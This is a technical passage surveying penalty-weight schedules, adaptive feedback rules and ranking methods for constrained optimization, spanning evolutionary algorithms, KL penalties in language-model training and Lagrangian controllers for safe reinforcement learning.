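| 2 | 5 | (−0.832, −1.180) | 0.083 |
| 3 | 50 | (−0.816, −1.159) | 0.008 |
| True optimum | | (−0.816, −1.155) | 0 |

The first stage had no penalty because the starting point was feasible and the method penalizes an inequality only after a stage has ended by violating it. The search went straight to an infeasible corner. The second stage brought it most of the way back to the feasible region, and the tenfold increase in weight that followed reduced the violation by a factor of ten, as expected from the theory of quadratic penalties.

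The speed of cooling mattered a great deal. One problem was to minimize 0.01x₁² + x₂², subject mainly to x₁x₂ ≥ 25. The standard schedule did not produce good results, but when Michalewicz and Attia started τ at 5 and only halved it each time, the second stage ended very close to the optimum at (15.81, 1.58). A likely reason is that a heavy penalty turns the curve x₁x₂ = 25 into a narrow, bent valley that the search has to follow from the region where the two variables are equal, while a light penalty lets the search cut across.

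A year later, Michalewicz found a problem that needed faster cooling instead. On this task, which had ten variables, dividing τ by 100 after each stage rather than by 10 improved the results significantly. The temperature method gave the best results on three of the five problems in that comparison, but the user could discover whether a problem needed slower or faster cooling only by trying both.

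### Thirteen problems under one rule

Runarsson and Yao tested the Joines and Houck rule on 13 benchmark problems, with 30 runs on each. They used the same evolutionary algorithm to test their own method, stochastic ranking, which sorts candidates without a penalty weight. Differences in the results therefore come from how each method treats constraints.

Stochastic ranking did better than the linear rule with weight g/2 on ten problems in the best, median, mean and worst results. The two methods tied on one problem and had mixed results on the other two. On g03 the linear rule never produced a feasible solution.

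Squaring the weight improved the results on most problems. On g03, feasible solutions now appeared. On g09, however, the linear rule had beaten stochastic ranking by median, mean and worst result, and the squared rule lost that advantage. The squared rule still did better than stochastic ranking only on g02.

The problems' Lagrange multipliers help explain why no single exponent worked. For four of the problems, dividing the largest multiplier by twice the weight, as for g04 earlier, gives the approximate violation that the penalty leaves at generation 1,750:

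| Problem | Largest multiplier | Violation with r = g/2 | Violation with r = (g/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| g09 | 1.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| g03 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
| g04 | 809 | 0.46 | 0.0005 |
| g10 | 5,211 | About 3 | 0.003 |

The approximation is crude for violations as large as 3, but the weight is clearly far too small in that case. On g03, an equality constraint has a tolerance of 0.0001 on either side, so the permitted band is 0.0002 wide. The linear rule ends with its target 0.003 outside that band. The squared rule ends so close to the edge that ordinary mutations can land inside, which is probably why it found feasible solutions.

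For g09, the linear rule was already accurate enough, and squaring it mainly made the weight rise faster. The weight reaches 100 at generation 200 under the linear rule and at generation 20 under the squared one, so over-penalization can set in much earlier.

Michalewicz saw the same effect with this rule in 1995 and wrote that the weight often "grows too fast to be useful". In most of those experiments, the best candidate appeared in an early generation, and the search then had little chance of leaving the local optimum it had found. The rule did very well, however, on the two problems with quadratic objectives.

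### Where a low starting weight leads

A steeper schedule cannot correct a bad start to the search. Runarsson and Yao point out that most dynamic methods begin with a weight below the useful range, so the search at first minimizes the objective alone and moves toward the unconstrained optimum. This helps if the constrained optimum is nearby, but if it is far away, the early generations move the population in the wrong direction.

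Michalewicz's second problem (g10) shows how hard it can be for a search to return to the feasible region. One of the problem's variables equals 1,000 at the unconstrained minimum and 5,110 at the constrained minimum. In ten runs, the Joines and Houck rule returned objective values between 3,117 and 6,056. These are all below the constrained minimum of 7,049, so every run ended at an infeasible point. The median solution, with a value of 4,213, violated three constraints by more than 0.1 each.

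The final weight was large enough to discourage this. Under the squared rule, which Michalewicz gives as the standard choice, three violations of 0.1 together add a penalty of 187,500 at generation 5,000, while the infeasible solution's advantage over the true optimum was only about 2,800. Feasible designs would have scored far better, but the population had apparently become too uniform to reach them. Michalewicz attributes the failure to the problem's linear constraints. The temperature method, which never violates linear constraints, returned a feasible median solution of 8,206, though this was still 16% above the optimum.

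A schedule therefore has to suit both the scale of the problem and the position of its unconstrained optimum, and the user usually knows neither before the first run.

### Dividing β by the iteration number

A KL penalty can also follow a schedule. If the best policy lies far from the reference, a fixed β eventually holds training back. One response is to lower β over time. Another is to keep β fixed and replace the reference with the current policy every so often, which is called a reference reset. Liu and colleagues introduced resets in *ProRL* because the KL term was starting to outweigh the reward.

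Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two. In theory they should lead to the same place. Each round of training with a reset multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, so after k rounds the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref exp(kR/β).

A single round with coefficient β/k and the original reference has the same optimum. They therefore tested a schedule that uses β, β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds, always measuring divergence from the original model.

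The task was to summarize Reddit posts. A gold reward model stood in for human judgment, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the schedule clearly beat a fixed β, but neither the schedule nor any fixed β matched resets. One comparison used a β of 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, which should give the same optimum after five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

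Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that, after a reset, the penalty keeps the policy close to the good region found in the previous round, whereas lowering β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

In the earlier two-response example, suppose the better response has a reward 1 higher and β starts at 0.5. Each completed round raises that response's log-odds by 2, so the policy has moved 4 units when the third round begins. The target for that round is 6 under either method. With a reset, the penalty starts from zero and grows by 0.5 per unit. Under the schedule, β is now 0.17, so the penalty already cancels two thirds of the reward gap but grows by 0.17 per unit. The reset therefore lets the policy advance faster, although its penalty grows three times as fast as the policy departs from its latest position.

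Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model is often wrong at sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy causes a large drop in score. During each round, the size of the gradient jumped and then fell, mostly after the reward had stopped rising. As it fell, the policy moved to a flatter region and the proxy made smaller errors on the policy's own summaries. On this account, resets work because each round continues until the policy reaches a flat region, and the next round starts from there.

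The formula assumes a penalty with the correct gradient, but Ackermann and colleagues put the standard estimate from their training software into the loss. That estimate is normally k3, which leads to a different optimum. In the two-response example, where the better response starts at a probability of 1%, three rounds with k3 would bring it to about 94% with resets and 84% with the schedule, instead of 80% for both. Part of the difference between the two methods in the comparison may therefore come from how far each moves the policy.

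Resets did not always help. These are the shares of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own reference summary:

| Model | Fixed β | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On a second task, following general instructions, resets and a tuned fixed β performed about equally at two model sizes, but the fixed β did better at the largest, by 52.8% to 49.2%. Directly penalizing the size of the gradient beat both at all three sizes. Resets also add settings. Longer rounds gave better results but required more computation, and Ackermann and colleagues searched values of β several times larger with resets than without them.

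### Lowering β to zero

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate questions into database queries, with a reward based mainly on whether the query returns the correct rows. They set the penalty coefficient to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

They compared this schedule with β = 0 throughout, using a small model from the Gemma 4 family. With the schedule, accuracy on 1,534 test questions was 2.09 percentage points higher, or about 32 questions. The difference was 1.96 points when the program sampled 16 queries and took a majority vote on their results.

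They attribute the gain to a slower loss of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. Without a penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, about half as fast, and the model kept improving past step 100.

The result supports having some penalty early on, but it does not show that lowering β is useful, because Kakkar and colleagues did not test a fixed positive β. A constant 0.005 or 0.001 might have done as well or better. Even the benefit of an early penalty is a little surprising, since the coefficient would normally offset only a few percent of the reward gap. Chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gain.

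### Why the schedules run in opposite directions

The evolutionary schedules begin with a weak penalty and end with a strong one, while both KL schedules do the reverse. Two KL examples are too few to establish a convention, but the two kinds of search start from different points, which is a reason to expect the difference.

An evolutionary algorithm usually starts from random candidates, most of which are infeasible when the constraints are tight. Only the final design has to be feasible, because nobody will build the intermediate ones. A strong penalty at the start would discard candidates that carry useful information, but if the penalty is weak at the end, the algorithm could return an unusable design.

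Language-model training starts at the reference policy, where the divergence is zero and so satisfies any cap. The policy can improve only by moving away from the reference, so the pressure from a fixed β grows as training succeeds, and lowering β allows further improvement. The intermediate policies also matter more than intermediate designs do, because each one generates the responses from which the next one learns. A policy that has stopped producing a certain kind of answer can no longer be rewarded for it.

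Increasing and decreasing schedules can therefore serve the same purpose of keeping the search varied until it finds a good solution. A strong penalty reduces variety in an evolutionary population by eliminating infeasible candidates, whereas in a language model, weakening the penalty reduces variety because the reward then concentrates probability on whichever answers succeeded first. Schedules matter because searches get stuck or stop early; if every stage reached its true optimum, the final weight alone would determine the result.

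Constrained reinforcement learning could either tighten or relax the cost limit d over training. Lowering d from a generous value to the required one follows the evolutionary pattern, in which the agent first learns to do the task and then learns to do it safely. Dual ascent behaves similarly even with a constant limit if the multiplier starts at zero, since the penalty then appears only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Early collisions are acceptable in a simulator, but on a physical robot they can do real damage, which is an argument for starting with a strict limit and relaxing it as the robot becomes more competent.

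The same concern about errors is a reason not to lower β when the reward is a learned model. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference, where a learned reward is least reliable. Kakkar and colleagues could remove the penalty at lower risk because their main reward was verifiable. With a learned reward model, it might be safer to follow the evolutionary order and raise β at the end of training. This would pull the policy back toward the reference, but it could also undo some of the real improvement.

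## Adjusting the penalty weight by feedback

An adaptive penalty adjusts the weight using measurements taken during the run, such as whether recent designs were feasible, how far the average cost is from its limit, or how far a language model has moved from its reference. A schedule, by contrast, raises the weight at the same pace whether the population is stuck outside the feasible region or deep inside it. Every adaptive rule has settings of its own, so it saves work only if those settings are easier to choose than the weight, or if one choice suits many problems.

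### Following the feasibility of the best candidates

Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule, as Coello Coello describes it, looks at the best candidate in each of the last k generations and then updates the weight r:

- If all k candidates were feasible, the rule divides r by a.
- If none was feasible, it multiplies r by b.
- Otherwise, r stays the same.

Both factors are greater than 1, and a is larger than b. If they were equal, an increase followed by a decrease would restore the old weight, and the weight could cycle between two values. With a = 3 and b = 2, a weight of 100 rises to 200 and then falls to 67, so the weight keeps taking new values.

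The rule's effect depends on the shape of the penalty. Bean and Hadj-Alouane squared the violations of inequality constraints, and the minimum of a squared penalty usually lies slightly outside the feasible region. If the population converged on that minimum, its best candidate would never be feasible, so r would keep growing until the remaining violation was too small for the search to detect. With an absolute-value penalty, r would fluctuate around the smallest weight that makes the penalty exact, which is the target of the minimum penalty rule.

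The user has to choose k, a, b and a starting weight. Coello Coello objects that it is unclear how to choose k, a and b. A small k lets chance events change the weight, while a large k delays every correction.

Rasheed used a similar rule for engineering problems, including the design of a supersonic transport aircraft. The rule raises the weight if the best candidate is infeasible and lowers it if the whole population is feasible. This keeps the search near the boundary of the feasible region, where the optimum often lies. Rasheed also gave a formula for the starting weight, but it assumes that the objective and the constraints have similar magnitudes.

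### The near-feasible threshold

Coit, Smith and Tate (1996), in *Adaptive Penalty Methods for Genetic Optimization of Constrained Combinatorial Problems*, combined feedback from the search with a measure of distance that changes over time. The feedback consists of two records: F, the best objective value of any feasible candidate so far, and A, the best value of any candidate, feasible or not. For a minimization problem with one constraint, a candidate with violation v receives the penalty

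(F − A) × (v / T)ᵏ,

where T is the near-feasible threshold, the distance at which the user considers a candidate reasonably close to feasible. The exponent, written k here, is usually 2.

Suppose the best feasible design costs 100, the best design of any kind costs 80, and the threshold T is 2. An infeasible design that costs 80 and has a violation of 2 gets a penalty of 20, so it ties with the best feasible design. If its violation were 1, the penalty would be 5 and it would rank ahead, while a violation of 4 would raise the penalty to 80 and put it far behind. The threshold is therefore the violation at which the penalty cancels the cost advantage of the best infeasible design.

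Restating the objective in different units changes F − A by the same factor, so the penalty adjusts automatically. It does not adjust to the units of the constraint, which the user has to take into account when choosing T. The threshold also shrinks during the run, according to

T = T₀ / (1 + ct),

where t is the generation number. The user has to set T₀, the rate c and the exponent. If T falls from 2 to 1 in the example, the equivalent weight on the squared violation rises from 5 to 20. The method thus still contains a preset schedule, and Coello Coello warns that T must not approach zero too quickly or too slowly.

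The two records can also cause problems. If F is much worse than A, every infeasible candidate receives a large penalty, and if the two are equal, no infeasible candidate is penalized.

Coit and colleagues tested the method on arranging facilities of unequal area and on choosing backup components to make a system reliable within cost and weight limits. They reported that it was robust to the random seed, the parameter settings, the number and severity of constraints, and the problem instance. These results are unusually strong support for an adaptive penalty, but Coello Coello noted in 2002 that the method had apparently been used only on combinatorial problems.

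Coello Coello's method evolves pairs of penalty weights in a second population and tests each pair by running the main population with it for several generations. Instead of two weights, the user must choose four settings (the size of each population and the number of generations for each), and the method can require many more evaluations.

### Why dual ascent overshoots

Dual ascent changes the multiplier in proportion to the gap between the cost and its limit. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, gives an example with a starting multiplier of 0.001, a step size of 0.035, a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 50. A plain step gives

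0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

The library weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ), so this single step would raise the cost's weight from 0.1% to 47%.

However, SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, which scales its steps by the size of recent gradients. Adam's first step is about 0.035 whatever the violation, so λ would rise only to 0.036. If the cost stayed at 50, λ would take 25 updates to reach 0.876. The same step size can therefore have very different effects in two programs.

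A simple model shows why dual ascent overshoots. Suppose the correct multiplier is 1. In each round of training, the average cost falls by 10 for every unit by which λ exceeds 1, and rises by 10 for every unit by which λ falls short. The limit is 25, the cost starts at 45, and λ starts at its correct value. With a step size of 0.01, plain dual ascent gives:

| Round | Multiplier λ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
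| 0 | 1.00 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 29.2 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 44.7 |

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, even while the cost is falling fast. It peaks when the cost reaches the limit, and is then so high that it pushes the cost far below the limit. By round 20, the multiplier and the cost are nearly back where they started.

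Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The multiplier is a running total of past violations times the step size, which engineers call integral control. Under such a rule, the violation and the multiplier typically oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the table, and Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern when training a simulated robot. They draw on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which showed that the solution and the multiplier together move like an oscillator. The curvature of the objective and the constraint damps this motion. The model above has no curvature, so its oscillation never dies out.

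A second cause of overshooting is that costs can exceed a limit by much more than they can fall below it. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) includes the example of a policy that must be safe with a probability of 99.9%. A perfectly safe policy lowers the running total by only 0.001 per round. If an early policy is safe only half the time, a single round adds 0.499, which takes 499 perfectly safe rounds to cancel.

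Limits on average cost have the same problem. In experiments by Yu, Song and colleagues (*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), an unconstrained four-legged Ant had an average cost of 958, against a limit of 25. With plain dual ascent, it would take 37 rounds at zero cost to cancel what one such round adds to the running total. Peng and colleagues address this by slowing the total's growth when the violation is above one threshold and stopping it above a higher one. This adds three settings, the two thresholds and the amount of slowing.

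### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit; I is the running total of Δ, set to zero whenever it would go negative; and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term, and dual ascent is the case where K_P and K_D are zero.

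The proportional term reacts to a violation immediately and disappears when the violation ends. Adding it to the model above, with a gain of 0.05, raises λ to 2.2 in the first round. The cost falls to 26 after two rounds, never drops below 20, and stays within 1 of the limit from round 12 onward.

Peng and colleagues point out that an ordinary quadratic penalty is already proportional control, since its push on the policy grows with the violation. A proportional term alone has the same weakness as the quadratic penalty, because it pushes only while some violation remains. The integral term removes the remaining violation, as the multiplier estimate does in the augmented Lagrangian method.

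The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can raise the penalty weight before the cost reaches its limit. It does not slow a falling cost. On one of the tasks that Stooke and colleagues tested, it removed the overshoot that remained with only the proportional and integral terms. Because cost measurements are noisy, the researchers smoothed the proportional and derivative terms.

They also tested how sensitive the controller is to its gains. With dual ascent, increasing K_I made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but very high values reduced the return because the multiplier swung between extremes. On a task with a 12-jointed robot, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 suppressed most oscillations for K_I above 0.0001, and returns remained fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so the usable range of K_I was about a thousandfold. Adding the proportional term also reduced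 total violations on all four tasks tested for K_I below 0.1.

Gains still depend on units. Spoor and colleagues used a gradient rescaling method from Stooke and colleagues, who tested it by multiplying rewards by 0.1 and 10. The training curves were nearly identical with rescaling but differed dramatically without it.

### The jump at the cost limit

Yu and colleagues point out that the optimal multiplier for a fixed policy, which dual ascent is meant to approach, jumps from its minimum to its maximum when the average cost crosses the limit. The only part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ is λ(d − c), where c is the average cost and d is the limit. If λ can range from 0 to 10, this term is smallest at λ = 0 when the cost is below the limit and at λ = 10 when it is above. With a limit of 25, a cost of 24.9 results in no penalty and a cost of 25.1 results in the maximum, even if the program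 measures the cost perfectly. Dual ascent smooths out the jump by taking small steps, which cause the delay described above.

Adding λ²/(2b) to the expression, for some positive b, removes the jump. The best multiplier is then b(c − d) for costs above the limit, up to the maximum. This is proportional control again, and it still applies no penalty until the policy exceeds the limit.

Yu and colleagues make the penalty start earlier by adding a second average cost, m, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return. They adjust the multiplier according to c + m − d, where c is the ordinary average cost and d is the limit. If every episode has the same cost, c and m are equal, so the penalty starts when that cost passes half the limit.

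Ant exceeded its limit in 38.7% of training updates with ordinary dual ascent and in 6.7% with the new rule. For the two-legged Walker2d, the figures were 41.7% and 13.0%. Starting early accounted for only part of the improvement, since a simpler version that compared only m with half the limit still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

These measurements do not include a PID controller, but Yu and colleagues compared their method's final results with those of one on HASARD, a benchmark whose agents see first-person images. Their method met the average cost limit in all 18 settings. The PID controller exceeded it in nine, though never by more than 5%, so a slightly stricter limit during training might have fixed that. The PID controller also had a lower average reward in 17 settings. However, its results came from archived runs, so the comparison is less controlled.

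### Estimating what else moves the cost

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another method from engineering. The program keeps a running estimate of everything other than the multiplier that changes the cost, including random noise and the policy's own learning. It then adjusts the multiplier to cancel this disturbance.

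They also replace the fixed limit with one that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the original limit, which prevents a large initial violation from causing an abrupt response. The method therefore combines feedback with a schedule. Zhang and colleagues show that PID control is a special case.

They measured the share of training during which the cost was over its limit:

| Task and algorithm | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
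|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The new controller had the lowest rate in every row, but it made little difference with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. The RacecarGoal results with PPO also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points for all three controllers.

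### Controllers for the KL coefficient

The 2017 paper that introduced PPO included a version with an adaptive KL penalty. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses that version's rule to adjust β, the weight of the penalty on divergence from the previous round's policy, with a target divergence of 0.02. After each round, the program doubles β if the average divergence is at least 1.5 times the target (0.03) and halves it if the divergence is at most the target divided by 1.5 (about 0.013). Between these values, β stays the same. The paper uses a separate, fixed coefficient for divergence from the frozen reference.

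PPO's rule is much like Bean and Hadj-Alouane's, since both multiply the weight, divide it or leave it alone. But PPO multiplies and divides by the same factor, so it can fall into the kind of cycle that Bean and Hadj-Alouane wanted to avoid. When policy changes are small, the divergence at the optimum is proportional to 1/β², so doubling β cuts the divergence to a quarter. For example, if a divergence of 0.04 makes the program double β, the divergence falls to 0.01. The program then halves β, and the divergence returns to 0.04. In practice, a round of training often stops before the optimum, so the divergence responds less to changes in β and such a cycle is less likely.

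Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used a gentler rule to control a language model's divergence from the frozen reference. The rule computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, and limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It multiplies the result by a gain of 0.1 and changes the penalty weight β by the resulting fraction. If the divergence is 9 and the target is 6, the relative error is 0.5, which is limited to 0.2, so β rises by 2%.

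A divergence of 60 would also raise β by only 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, which protects training from noisy measurements but makes the controller slow to correct a badly chosen starting value. Within the limits, each change is proportional to the error, and the changes accumulate, so the rule is integral control of the logarithm of β. It can overshoot for the same reason as dual ascent.

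One clear advantage of a target divergence over a fixed β is that a rough target may be good enough where a rough β would not be. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, sizable errors in divergence did little harm to quality, but the same is not true of errors in β. The target still has to suit the reward model.

Adjusting β also helps only if the penalty reduces the divergence. With the k1 estimate in the loss, the divergence could stay high while the controller raised β to its maximum.

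### Does feedback remove the need for tuning?

These are the main settings that the user of each rule has to choose:

| Rule | Settings |
|---|---|
| Feasibility of the last k best candidates | Starting weight, k, two factors |
| Near-feasible threshold | Starting threshold, rate of shrinkage, exponent |
| Dual ascent | Starting multiplier, step size |
| PID control | Three gains, amount of smoothing |
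| Disturbance rejection | Two gains, speed of the path to the limit |
| Smoothed response with early start | Maximum multiplier, b, weighting of episodes |
| Doubling or halving β | Starting β, target divergence, width of the band, factor |
| Clipped change in β | Starting β, target divergence, gain, clipping range |

The reinforcement learning rules also need a cost limit, which is part of the problem definition. A KL target is instead a tuning choice, because reaching a particular divergence is not a goal in itself.

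Spoor and colleagues tested whether one group of settings can serve many problems. They compared dual ascent and PID control with the fixed multipliers from their sweep, at the same two cost limits for each task. Dual ascent used the same step size throughout, 0.035, and so did PID control with its gains. These are the average costs at the end of training, over ten seeds:

| Task (limits) | Dual ascent, lower limit | PID, lower limit | Dual ascent, higher limit | PID, higher limit |
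|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (10, 25) | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal (10, 25) | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button (10, 25) | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push (10, 25) | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Hopper (25, 400) | 24.5 | 26.6 | 358 | 347 |
| Walker2d (25, 400) | 22.6 | 29.8 | 382 | 418 |
| HalfCheetah (25, 400) | 22.3 | 16.8 | 315 | 387 |
| Ant (25, 400) | 27.8 | 18.6 | 323 | 377 |

No method was consistently best. Among the methods that met the limit, dual ascent had the highest return in seven of the 16 cases, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit.

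Dual ascent exceeded the limit in four cases, never by more than 11%, compared with seven cases for the fixed multipliers. It used one step size, which replaced the sweep.

Dual ascent did not always find the best policy within those limits. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, its average return was 2,940, compared with 4,089 for the fixed multiplier, which also met the limit. All three methods used gradient rescaling, so these results do not show how well one step size would work across tasks with different units.

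PID control also exceeded its limit in seven cases, which seems to contradict Stooke and colleagues. The choice of gains is the most likely reason. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. Their step size for dual ascent was 350 times this K_I.

On Goal with a limit of 10, the PID policies ended with an average cost of 27.5. When the cost is 17.5 above the limit, the integral term takes about 570 of the run's 1,750 rounds to raise the multiplier by 1, and the proportional term adds less than 0.002. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, although on different tasks. The PID controller in this comparison therefore probably behaved much like slow dual ascent, which would explain why its cost on Goal was nearly the same at both limits.

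Individual runs varied widely, as they did with the fixed multipliers. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the PID policies had an average cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

The newer controllers are also sensitive to their own settings. Zhang and colleagues varied one of their controller's gains on RacecarGoal, and the cost was over its limit during 70% of training with a gain of 1, 33% with 0.1 and 20% with 0.01. All three values beat the PID baseline, at 79%, but lowering the gain from 1 to 0.01 made a larger difference (50 percentage points) than replacing PID with the new controller at a gain of 1 (9 points). Yu and colleagues found less sensitivity in the final results. When they varied b from 0.1 to infinity on one task, the final cost always stayed below the limit and the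 rewards were between 3,086 and 3,200.

### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against learning the multiplier. They build on Safe-RLHF, a method that trains a language model with a reward model for helpfulness, a cost model for harmfulness and a multiplier that changes during training. They object mainly that dual methods guarantee safety only on average over the successive policies. But a developer releases a single policy, and averaging the parameters of many large models is impractical.

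They instead maximize

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d)

with a constant λ. The penalty is zero whenever the average cost is within the limit, so the limit affects training, unlike with an ordinary fixed multiplier. This is the absolute-value penalty of classical optimization, which becomes exact at a finite weight. Its kink can also hold a policy at the limit when the best policy has to mix two behaviors.

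The best feasible policy incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective must score at least as well. Its reward is therefore at least as high, and its excess cost is at most the difference in reward divided by the penalty weight λ. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, setting λ to R_max/ε keeps the excess to at most ε. For rewards up to 10 and an excess of at most 0.01, this gives a λ of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the difference in reward can then be as large as 2R_max, so λ would have to be twice as large.

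The guarantee applies to the best policy for the penalized objective, which training may not reach. Deb's welded-beam runs missed the optimum of their penalized objective when the weight was large. Pandit and colleagues did not use the bound to set λ. They tuned it by hand, trying several values and choosing one that balanced helpfulness and safety.

The penalty used by Pandit and colleagues also makes the jump that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove, with the weight on cost going from zero below the limit to its maximum above it. This ensures that every violation gets the full penalty at once, but a policy near its limit can switch back and forth between two very different updates. Peng and colleagues report that large penalties tend to cause rapid oscillations.

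Human judges compared the new model's responses with Safe-RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new model's on 677 prompts and Safe-RLHF's on 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred the new model's on 602 and Safe-RLHF's on 503, with 67 ties. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model. The old one often rated harmless responses as unsafe because they contained words such as "dangerous", so they trained the new one on 2,500 examples labeled safe or unsafe. The better cost model could have produced much of the improvement with either kind of penalty.

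## Replacing the weight with a ranking rule or a limit

Feedback rules change the penalty weight during a run, but they still add the penalty to the objective. Researchers in evolutionary computation also developed methods that keep the two separate. These methods work because an evolutionary algorithm only needs to rank candidates, which it can do without a combined score. Language-model researchers have mostly used a different approach, in which the developer sets a limit and training finds the weight.

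### Deb's three comparison rules

Deb's genetic algorithm picks parents by tournament: it draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. Deb defined "better" with three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller constraint violation wins.

The rules never weigh an objective value against a constraint violation, so the user has no penalty weight to choose. They can also save computation, because the program does not have to compute the objective value of an infeasible design.

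The ranking rules do not specify how to combine the violations of several constraints. Deb normalizes each constraint and adds up the violations. The scaling affects how much each constraint counts relative to the others only when both candidates are infeasible.

In the earlier example with candidates A, B and C, Deb's rules give the order C, B, A, the same as any weight above 1. The rules therefore amount to permanent over-penalization and carry the same risk of settling too early that Deb saw with large weights on the welded beam. To counter this risk, Deb's algorithm uses niching, which keeps feasible candidates spread out, and a controlled form of mutation. On nine test problems, it repeatedly came closer to the true optimum than earlier published results.

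Runarsson and Yao tested the same ordering without those additions. It did about as well as their own method on seven of their 13 problems and worse on the other six. Those six include all four problems with equality constraints, whose feasible regions are very thin bands, and g12, whose feasible region consists of 729 separate spheres. On such problems, a search often has to pass through infeasible candidates to reach better solutions, but Deb's rules rank every infeasible candidate below every feasible one.

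### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao's own method, stochastic ranking, gives infeasible candidates with good objective values a chance to rank high. The user chooses a probability P, and the program sorts the population as follows:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Go through the list from front to back, comparing each candidate with the next one.
3. If both are feasible, compare them by objective. If at least one is infeasible, compare them by objective with probability P and by violation otherwise.
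4. Swap the two if the worse one is in front.
5. Repeat the sweep until one full sweep changes nothing, or until the number of sweeps equals the number of candidates.

With P at 0, this gives the same order as Deb's rules. With P at 1, only the objective counts.

A penalty weight also controls how many comparisons the objective determines, but indirectly, through the critical penalty coefficients of the current population. In stochastic ranking, P directly sets the probability that the objective determines a comparison, so rescaling the objective does not affect the ranking.

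P should be slightly below one half, so that the sorting favors feasibility. Its exact value matters because a small bias adds up over many comparisons. Suppose a candidate is compared 200 times with neighbors that have worse objective values but smaller violations. Its chance of winning more than half of the comparisons is about 0.2% at P = 0.4, 7% at 0.45, 22% at 0.475 and 47% at 0.5. Additional sweeps strengthen the bias, so the number of sweeps is effectively a second setting. Runarsson and Yao kept it fixed and varied only P.

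With P = 0.45, all 30 runs reached the optimum on six of the 13 problems. Runarsson and Yao reported better results than the best recent evolutionary method on nearly all the problems, using at most 350,000 evaluations per run compared with the other method's 1.4 million. The exception was g02, where their best run was better but their average was worse.

Raising P to 0.475 improved the results on most problems, especially g13, but on g10 only 6 of 30 runs found a feasible solution. On g06, 20 of 30 runs found the optimum at 0.45, and all 30 did at 0.425. The best value still depended on the problem, and a change of 0.025 could determine whether a run succeeded.

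Sensitivity to P is still less of a problem than sensitivity to a penalty weight. The largest Lagrange multipliers of g09 and g10 are about 1 and 5,000, so the two problems need very different weights, yet a P of 0.45 gave good results on nearly all 13 problems. Some of the trouble with g10 also came from the search algorithm, since results improved significantly when Runarsson and Yao slowed the adaptation of mutation sizes to a quarter of the usual speed.

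### Ranking policies instead of designs

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) later applied stochastic ranking to constrained reinforcement learning in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, using it to rank robot controllers. Xin Yao, who had developed the method with Runarsson, co-wrote the paper.

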